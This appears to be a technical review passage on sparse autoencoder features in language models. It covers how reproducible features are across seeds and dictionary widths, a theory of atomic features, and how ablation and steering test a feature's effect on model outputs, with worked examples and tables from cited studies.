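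| Design | L0 | Variance explained | Features found in at least 95% of runs | Features found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

In the main TopK setting, the unstable features fired on 0.18% of tokens and the stable ones on 0.44%. Labels mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones. Removing unstable features damaged the reconstruction less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. In a list for "bank", a feature for a fragment of the spelling is therefore more likely to be specific to a single training run than a feature for a broad topic.

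A second dictionary may still capture a feature's information even if none of its own features match. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features occupy similar regions of activation space in every run, even though the individual directions change. They reproduced this with 100 artificial concepts in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the concepts in a single plane. Dictionaries recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that different ways of dividing a shared region can cause instability, but not that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

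Recurrence also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which label scores often fail to do. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, although labels could still get high detection scores. This is the best available response to the random-network results. But recurrence doesn't show that a label is right or that a feature means anything to a human. The features that Delisle and Tan found nearly parallel to the direction of greatest variance also recurred in every run.

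Two public dictionaries may not come from independent training runs. Paulo and Belrose report that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between two of them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between dictionaries with different seeds.

### Retraining with another width

When dictionaries differ in width, an unmatched feature in the larger one may represent something the smaller one missed, or it may combine features that the smaller one kept separate. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) developed a test for this called stitching in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, using dictionaries with 768 to 98,304 features for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. They added a feature from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. The error fell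 if the feature supplied new information, and rose if the smaller dictionary already represented that information, because the reconstruction then included it twice.

Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce the reconstruction error. Of the 1,536 features in one dictionary, 657 (43%) had no match above that level in the 768-feature dictionary. One of them fired on "make sure", and its closest matches had similarities of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary reconstructed activations particularly badly on texts where this feature fired, so it had probably missed the phrase altogether.

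Other features in large dictionaries turned out to be combinations of simpler ones. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder columns of a 49,152-feature dictionary, to rebuild each column from about four of 2,304 more basic directions. It rebuilt the column for Albert Einstein from directions for science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E, among others. The basic directions explained only 55% of the variance of the columns, so a feature like this may contain information that they don't capture.

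The sparsity penalty encourages such combinations. With three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can use six features and activate two for a blue square, or use nine and activate one. The nine-feature version is sparser but adds no information. An analyst who finds a "river bank" feature in a wide dictionary should check whether a narrower one represents the same tokens with separate features for rivers and for "bank". Neither description is wrong, and Leask and colleagues recommend trying several widths and choosing the one that suits the task.

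### A testable theory of atomic features

These results have led many researchers to doubt that there is a correct set of features to find. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there could be one after all. They assume that a model's representation of an input x is

f(x) = z₁(x) a₁ + z₂(x) a₂ + … + z_M(x) a_M

where the directions a₁ to a_M are the atoms and at most K of the M activations are above zero on any input. They also require that small combinations of atoms stay distinguishable from one another. If the inputs cover a rich enough range of combinations, they prove that these atoms are the only efficient description. Any smaller dictionary that describes every input exactly must allow at least 2K active features.

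Real dictionaries are too small to contain every atom, and they only approximate the activations. The main theorem, the recovery principle, states that a well-trained dictionary with m features still recovers atom i if

pᵢ ≥ C × (the combined frequency of all atoms less common than the m-th)

where pᵢ is the share of inputs on which the atom is active and C is a constant. The proof needs a suitable K and assumes that any atom sometimes occurs without any other given atom. A separate theorem covers the case where a specific atom always comes with a general one.

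The theory predicts that small dictionaries share features with all larger ones, that two dictionaries trained on different data share the features common in both datasets, and that a general feature lost through splitting returns once the dictionary is wide enough. Peng and colleagues tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two models that turn whole texts into vectors.

- About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a match, at a cosine of 0.7, in every one of the five larger dictionaries.
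- Between 26% and 59% of features matched across different training data. For principal components, the figure was at most 15%, with a median of 1%.
- A feature for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then more accurate again at the largest widths.

The dip in the last result disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest. This fits the earlier evidence that setting L0 too low damages features, and suggests that some splitting comes from a low L0 rather than from width.

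The theory is also consistent with the finding that wider dictionaries agree less across seeds. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of features that the theorem guarantees to be reproducible grows with the square root of the dictionary's size. Going from 4,096 to 65,536 features would multiply that number by four but reduce its share of the dictionary to a quarter of its previous value. So a wider dictionary could contain more reproducible features but a smaller proportion of them.

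The results don't establish that atoms exist. Common patterns in text might recur across dictionaries even if the model had no unique set of features, and the comparison with principal components rules out only one alternative. The experiments also used vectors for whole texts, so the 70% figure may not hold for the residual stream at a single token. For now, the theory is a reason to give more weight to common features that persist as the dictionary grows.

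### How much evidence a claim needs

There is no agreed standard for how many contexts, corpora and seeds are enough. The minimums below are a judgement based on the calculations and experiments above. Each row adds to the one before it.

| Claim | Contexts | Corpora | Dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature fired on "bank" here | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It usually fires on "bank" in this kind of text | 50 to select it and 50 new ones to test it, with matched replacements | 1 | 1 |
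| It usually fires on "bank" in general | The same number for each sense in each corpus | 3 of different kinds | 1 |
| It does not depend on one training run | As above | 3 | 6 seeds, plus a second width |
| The model learned it in training | As above | 3 | As above, plus dictionaries for a randomly initialised copy |

Fifty test contexts are enough to estimate a firing rate to within about 14 percentage points. At least three corpora are needed because the neurons Bolukbasi and colleagues studied seemed to have a clear meaning in one corpus and a different meaning in another.

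The number of extra seeds needed depends on how often features recur across runs. A feature that appears in half of all runs has a 50% chance of matching in one new dictionary, 25% in both of two, and 3% in all of five. Two extra seeds are enough for a provisional claim, and five for a firm one. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their Gemma-2-2B dictionaries in about 12 hours on one A100 graphics processor, so five more would take about 60 hours. An analyst who can't spare that much computing time should attribute the finding to a named feature in a named dictionary, not to the model.

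Searching for a match in a new dictionary also means selecting from thousands of features. The analyst should choose a candidate by its decoder column or by its activations on half of the contexts, then check that it fires on the same tokens as the original feature in the other half. If no single feature matches, a small group may match together. That comparison needs a control, such as how well the same number of features matches a random direction, because enough decoder columns can combine to approximate almost any direction.

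## Testing whether a feature affects the model's output

A feature can fire on "bank" in every context and recur in every retrained dictionary without affecting the model's output. The encoder row determines when the feature fires, but the encoder is part of the dictionary and the model doesn't use it. Later layers receive only the activation vector, and their weights may not respond to the part that lies along the feature's decoder column. A feature can also affect the output in a way that its label doesn't suggest. To test for an effect, the analyst has to change the feature's activation and measure how the output changes.

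### Ablation and steering

Ablation tests whether an output depends on a feature that is already active. It takes six steps:

1. Choose the output to measure before seeing any results. For "bank", it could be the logit of "loan" as the next token.
2. Run the model on the text, and record this logit and the feature's activation fᵢ(x) on the token.
3. Subtract fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the activation vector at that position, then run the remaining layers.
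4. Record the change, which is the new logit minus the old one.
5. Do the same for control features that fire at the same position and add a vector of similar length.
6. Repeat this in many contexts and compare the feature's average effect with that of its controls.

The subtraction leaves the rest of the vector unchanged, including the part that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Replacing the whole vector with an edited reconstruction would mix the feature's effect with the reconstruction error. For a dense feature, setting the activation to its corpus mean is better than setting it to zero, because vectors without that feature may almost never occur in the model.

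Controls are necessary because removing almost any vector changes the logits a little. They need to match the feature in activation times decoder norm, since removing a barely active control would change the logits very little and make the feature's effect look large by comparison.

To steer with a feature, an analyst adds a multiple of its decoder column to the activations, or fixes the feature's activation at a high value, and then measures the change in the logits or in the model's text. The strength is hard to choose because too little has no visible effect and too much produces nonsense. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, set the strength by how far steering shifts the model's next-token predictions, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. They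 steered with random features as controls. Matching the size of the shift prevents a feature from seeming special only because it was steered more strongly.

Steering shows what the model does when the feature is stronger than usual, perhaps in a text where it would never fire on its own. Ablating the feature in an ordinary sentence containing "bank" is therefore better evidence of what it does there. Steering with a large amount of one direction can also make other features fire, through the interference described earlier.

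### A small numerical case

Suppose the dictionary is for the last layer. If we ignore the final rescaling, each logit is then the dot product of the activation vector and a token's unembedding row. The activation vector at "bank" is (4, 3). Feature A, labelled "financial institutions", contributes 3 × (1, 0) to this vector, and control feature B contributes 3 × (0, 1). The unembedding rows are (0.5, 0.2) for "loan" and (0.1, 0.2) for "boat".

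| Intervention | Vector | Logit of "loan" | Logit of "boat" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3) | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Ablate A | (1, 3) | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Ablate B | (4, 0) | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Steer A from 3 to 5 | (6, 3) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

Ablating A lowers the logit of "loan" by 1.5, and ablating the control lowers it by 0.6. But ablating the control also lowers the logit of "boat" by 0.6, so the difference between the two logits stays the same. Probabilities depend only on differences between logits. If these were the only two possible words, ablating A would cut the probability of "loan" from 83% to 60%, while ablating the control would leave it at 83%. The difference between two logits, or one logit minus the average over the vocabulary, is therefore a better measure than a single logit.

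### Ablating single-token features

Cho and colleagues ablated features tied to a single word, which they had selected by decoder alignment, in 208 layers across seven combinations of model and dictionary suite. Using 4,096 passages of 128 tokens, they subtracted each feature wherever it fired and measured the average change in the logit of the feature's own token. The controls were other features from the same dictionary whose average activation was within a factor of two of the ablated feature's.

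In 178 of the 208 layers, ablating single-token features lowered their tokens' logits significantly more than ablating the controls did, after correction for multiple tests. The last column of the table gives the share of features for which ablation no more than doubled the token's rank number among possible next tokens.

| Model | Dictionaries | Layers with a significant effect | Median change in logit | Token stayed within twice its rank |
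|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B | Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

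The effect is reliable but usually tiny. In every combination except Llama-3.1-8B, the median feature changes the odds of its token by less than 3%. The size of the effect varies widely by kind of word. The average logit change was −0.52 for numbers but −0.06 for content nouns, and only 13% of content-noun features moved the logit by more than 0.1. A feature for "bank" would probably pass a significance test but make little practical difference to the logit for "bank".

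The measure is also narrow. At the positions where a "bank" feature fires, the logit of "bank" shows how likely the model is to repeat "bank" as the next token. It doesn't show whether the model uses the feature to predict "loan".

The way Cho and colleagues selected the features may account for part of the effect. The selected features' decoder columns point towards the token's embedding, which Gemma 2 also uses for output, so subtracting such a column should lower the token's logit almost automatically. To check this, the researchers compared these single-token features with the most closely aligned other features they could find. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of the nine layers tested. In layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, however, the average change was −1.91 for single-token features and −1.32 for the comparison features, even though the comparison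 features were much less aligned with the token. Much of the effect in that layer may therefore come from the direction of the column, regardless of what the feature fires on.

The effect of ablating a feature also depends on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating features in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as ablating those in the first quarter. Ablating early features caused more disruption in the layers after them, which the researchers measured by applying the logit lens at each later layer. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't follow the same pattern, since its largest average drop in the logit was in layer 1. For an early-layer feature, it helps to record changes in later layers as well as at the output.

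### Why a null result can mislead

Cho and colleagues call the last column of the table "recovery". With Llama Scope, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank for 96% to 98% of features. They conclude that these features are locally redundant, meaning that other features make up for the missing one. Ablating features at 92% to 100% of layers significantly disrupted at least one later layer with Gemma Scope or BatchTopK dictionaries, but this was true of only 31% to 34% of layers with Llama Scope.

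The rank figures don't establish redundancy, though it is a plausible explanation. The researchers measured the rank at the same layer, immediately after the subtraction, so later layers could not have compensated. A token can also keep its rank because it had a large lead. If "bank" is 3 logits ahead of the next token and loses 0.4, it still ranks first. This would fit Llama-3.1-8B, where the logits fell the most but the ranks hardly moved. Recovery was also nearly 100% for control features, which had almost no effect on the logits, so the measure can't distinguish a redundant feature from an irrelevant one.

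The comparison also makes it hard to separate the effect of the dictionary from that of the model. In this part of the study, Cho and colleagues tested Llama Scope only on Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, and the other suites only on Gemma models. Gemma Scope and BatchTopK share base models, and between those two the choice of dictionary clearly matters. Across 627 pairs of features matched by token, ablation lowered the token's rank by an average of 278 places with BatchTopK and 196 with Gemma Scope. For the token "al" in layer 22 of Gemma-2-2B, the logit fell by 2.72 with one dictionary and 0.38 with the other.

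TopK dictionaries with different values of k, for layer 1 of Gemma-2-2B, provide better evidence for redundancy. The average change in logit shrank from −0.152 at k = 25 to −0.036 at k = 100. One explanation is that each feature carries less of the information when more features can fire on a token. JumpReLU dictionaries didn't show this trend, and the change was about −0.04 at every L0 tested.

Redundancy makes a null result hard to interpret. Suppose two features A and B both represent the financial sense of "bank", each with an activation of 1, and a later layer adds 4 × min(1, A + B) to the logit of "loan". The layer adds 4 when both features are intact and still adds 4 when either one is removed, so each feature seems to have no effect. Removing both reduces the contribution to zero.

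If ablating single features has no effect, an analyst should therefore ablate groups of features too. Good groups are active features with similar decoder columns, or all the active features that contribute along a probe's direction for the concept. The control is to ablate a group of unrelated active features whose combined contribution is a vector of about the same length. If ablating the concept's group also has no effect, the analyst has better grounds to conclude that the chosen output doesn't depend on the concept at that layer and position.

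### Effects that the weights predict

The effect may also appear somewhere the analyst didn't look. Liu and Deng predict a feature's effects from its decoder column and the model's weights, then test the predictions by ablation. In addition to computing the output-token score mentioned earlier, they multiply the column by the next layer's query and key matrices to predict the feature's effect on attention. A position's query determines which positions it takes information from, and its key determines how much attention it gets from later positions.

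Liu and Deng selected features whose ten most promoted output tokens formed a coherent group. They ablated 100 such features per layer in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in the logit of the token that the weights linked most strongly to each feature. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for features without a coherent group. In pairs with one feature of each kind, the selected feature had the larger effect 88% to 100% of the time.

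These changes are far larger than most in the single-token study, partly because the researchers tested each feature on the passage that activates it most and on the token it was expected to affect most. They matched the controls by norm and position, but if they did not also match activation strength, the controls may have been much less active than the tested features. The figures suggest that the weights predict which token will change, but they are not a good estimate of the typical effect size.

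About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 dictionaries passed the coherence test. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from nearly zero in the first layers to over 50% in the last. By these somewhat arbitrary cutoffs, many features have no clear set of promoted words. Some of them may affect the output through attention. When Liu and Deng ablated features with unusually concentrated effects on queries, the relevant attention pattern changed by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as when they ablated matched features. For features with concentrated effects on keys, it changed 9 to 37 times as much.

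Ablating a key feature at "bank" could therefore leave the next-token logit unchanged but change a prediction ten words later, if a later position would otherwise have attended to "bank". Measuring the logits at several later positions takes no extra runs of the model.

### Features that promote something else

Even a feature with a clear effect may not promote the concept that activates it. Liu and colleagues used the DAFI agent to describe what activates each Gemma Scope feature they studied and, separately, which tokens become more likely when the feature is amplified on text that activates it. Both descriptions passed their tests for 215 of 250 features across five layers of Gemma-2-2B. Of these 215, 70.7% promoted something other than what activated them.

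| Relation | Share | The feature fires on | The feature promotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 29.3% | Construction materials | "mortar", "limestone", "blocks" |
| Different but connected | 63.7% | Tourism | "Malibu", "Kauai", "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | "progress" and related forms | "whilst", "enquiry" |

The label "tourism" describes when the feature in the second row fires, but the feature makes particular destinations more likely. Amplifying the third feature to make the model write about progress would mainly produce British English.

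The 70.7% depends on how similar two meanings must be to count as the same concept. A language model sorted the features, and the researchers reviewed the results. The model's instructions required nearly identical meanings for the first category, not just a shared topic, so a looser definition could have counted tourism and tourist destinations as the same concept. When two researchers independently classified 40 features, they agreed on 70% of them. Language models also helped decide which descriptions passed. A second model, given the same evidence about outputs, matched 87% of the first model's decisions.

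Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared descriptions of 100 Gemma Scope features by hand, setting those based on top examples against those based on promoted tokens. The two descriptions were similar for 41% of features. For 23%, the promoted tokens suggested a more general concept, for another 23% the descriptions covered different aspects that made sense together, and for 13% they had no clear relation. One feature fires on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Neither description alone explains the feature, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

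Both studies included only features whose input and output descriptions had passed tests, so the percentages don't apply to features in general. They do show that a good label for a feature's inputs often predicts its effect poorly.

### Describing features by their effects

Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to label a feature by its effect on the model's output. VocabProj applies the logit lens to the feature's decoder column and lists the tokens with the highest and lowest scores. TokenChange amplifies the feature in 32 short random passages and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. A language model then turns either list into a description.

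To test each description, a judge model saw three sets of text, one produced by steering with the feature and two by steering with random features, and had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For residual-stream features in Gemma-2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with descriptions from top examples, 56% with those from VocabProj and 55% with those from TokenChange. Descriptions from top examples were better for predicting which texts activate a feature, and descriptions that combined all the evidence generally did best on both tests.

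The gap of six or seven points is modest, and 49% is well above chance, so labels from top examples are somewhat informative about effects. VocabProj also does worse in early layers, where many layers remain between a column and the output. Neither method suits a feature that can't be expressed naturally in words, such as one for position in a paragraph.

Descriptions of a feature's output effects can also help find inputs that activate it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as dead and wrote prompts based on the tokens those features promote and suppress. These prompts activated 62% of the residual-stream features and 9% of the MLP features. In 73% of the successful cases, a beginning-of-sequence token followed by a single word was enough.

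### Choosing features to steer with

The difference between what a feature responds to and how it affects the output also matters when choosing features for steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) computes two scores from the tokens that the logit lens assigns to a feature. The input score measures how well these tokens match the text on which the feature fires, and the output score measures how well they match what the model generates when the feature is amplified. Features with high output scores steered the model much better, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they seemed relevant to the concept. The study covers single residual-stream features in Gemma 2 models.

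Liu and colleagues compared three ways of selecting features on 500 steering tasks in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B, averaging performance across stricter and looser cutoffs. Choosing features by DAFI's descriptions and scores did 30.5% better than choosing by output score and 23.2% better than using every feature. These figures imply that choosing by output score did slightly worse than using every feature. The result covers only one layer of one model, but it is a reason to test each candidate directly rather than rely on a high output score alone.

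*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that increasing k, the number of top-ranked features used, didn't consistently improve steering with any of the ranking methods it tested. It also tested sets that kept the top half of each selection and replaced the rest with features drawn at random from ranks 0.5k to 1.5k. Some of these mixed sets outperformed the original top k. The best of many random sets will often score higher partly by luck, so a fair comparison would choose the set on some prompts and test it on others. Still, a feature's rank for "bank" is a poor substitute for measuring its effect on the output.

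### Features of the activations or of the model

An SAE learns from the activations at one layer, without information about how later layers use them. Some researchers therefore object that the features it finds may describe the activations without being the units in which the model computes.

Suppose a model receives two numbers, x and y, which always lie on a complicated curve in the training data, but none of the model's computations use the curve. A dictionary could still learn a feature for each short segment of the curve. Those features would fire consistently, have sensible labels and perhaps recur in every training run, because the curve is a real property of the data. Checking labels and comparing seeds would therefore not reveal that the model doesn't use the curve.

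The same can happen inside a computation. Suppose ten neurons together approximate x², and the next layer reads only one weighted sum of them. Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space then affects the next layer, and the other nine are by-products. Training a dictionary on the ten activations doesn't particularly favor the direction that the next layer reads. If thousands of such computations overlap, the by-products could all look related to some task without contributing to it.

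Ablation and steering can test whether a feature affects the model's output. If nothing changes when the analyst removes the curve features, the model probably doesn't use them. This works well for features with no effect, but a feature can also have an effect just because it overlaps with the direction the model uses. In the x² example, a feature with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to that direction would change the result half as much as a perfectly aligned feature of the same strength. Ablating it would clearly change the output, but that wouldn't show that the feature is one of the model's own units.

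Others reply that a dictionary doesn't need to match the model's units to be useful. If the model represents colour and shape separately but the dictionary has a feature for each coloured shape, an analyst can still recover the effect of "blue" by considering the features for all blue shapes together. The vector at a layer also contains the information that later layers need, so it is a sensible place to start. Critics answer that the same defence applies to individual neurons, which describe the activations exactly. The case for a dictionary then depends on its features being easier to understand than neurons, and the random-network and frozen-dictionary results show how hard that is to establish.

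A third response is to give the dictionary more information about the model. The options include transcoders, crosscoders, which learn from several layers together, and end-to-end SAEs, which are trained partly to keep the model's output the same. Both sides see these as improvements. But irrelevant structure in the data can survive from one layer to the next, so a transcoder or crosscoder could still learn features for the curve.

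For a single token, it is worth comparing the feature with other directions before crediting it with an effect. The analyst can subtract a vector of the same length along a difference of means for the concept, or along the decoder columns of neighbouring features, and measure the same logit. If several of these subtractions change the logit more than subtracting the feature does, the feature probably only overlaps with what the model uses.
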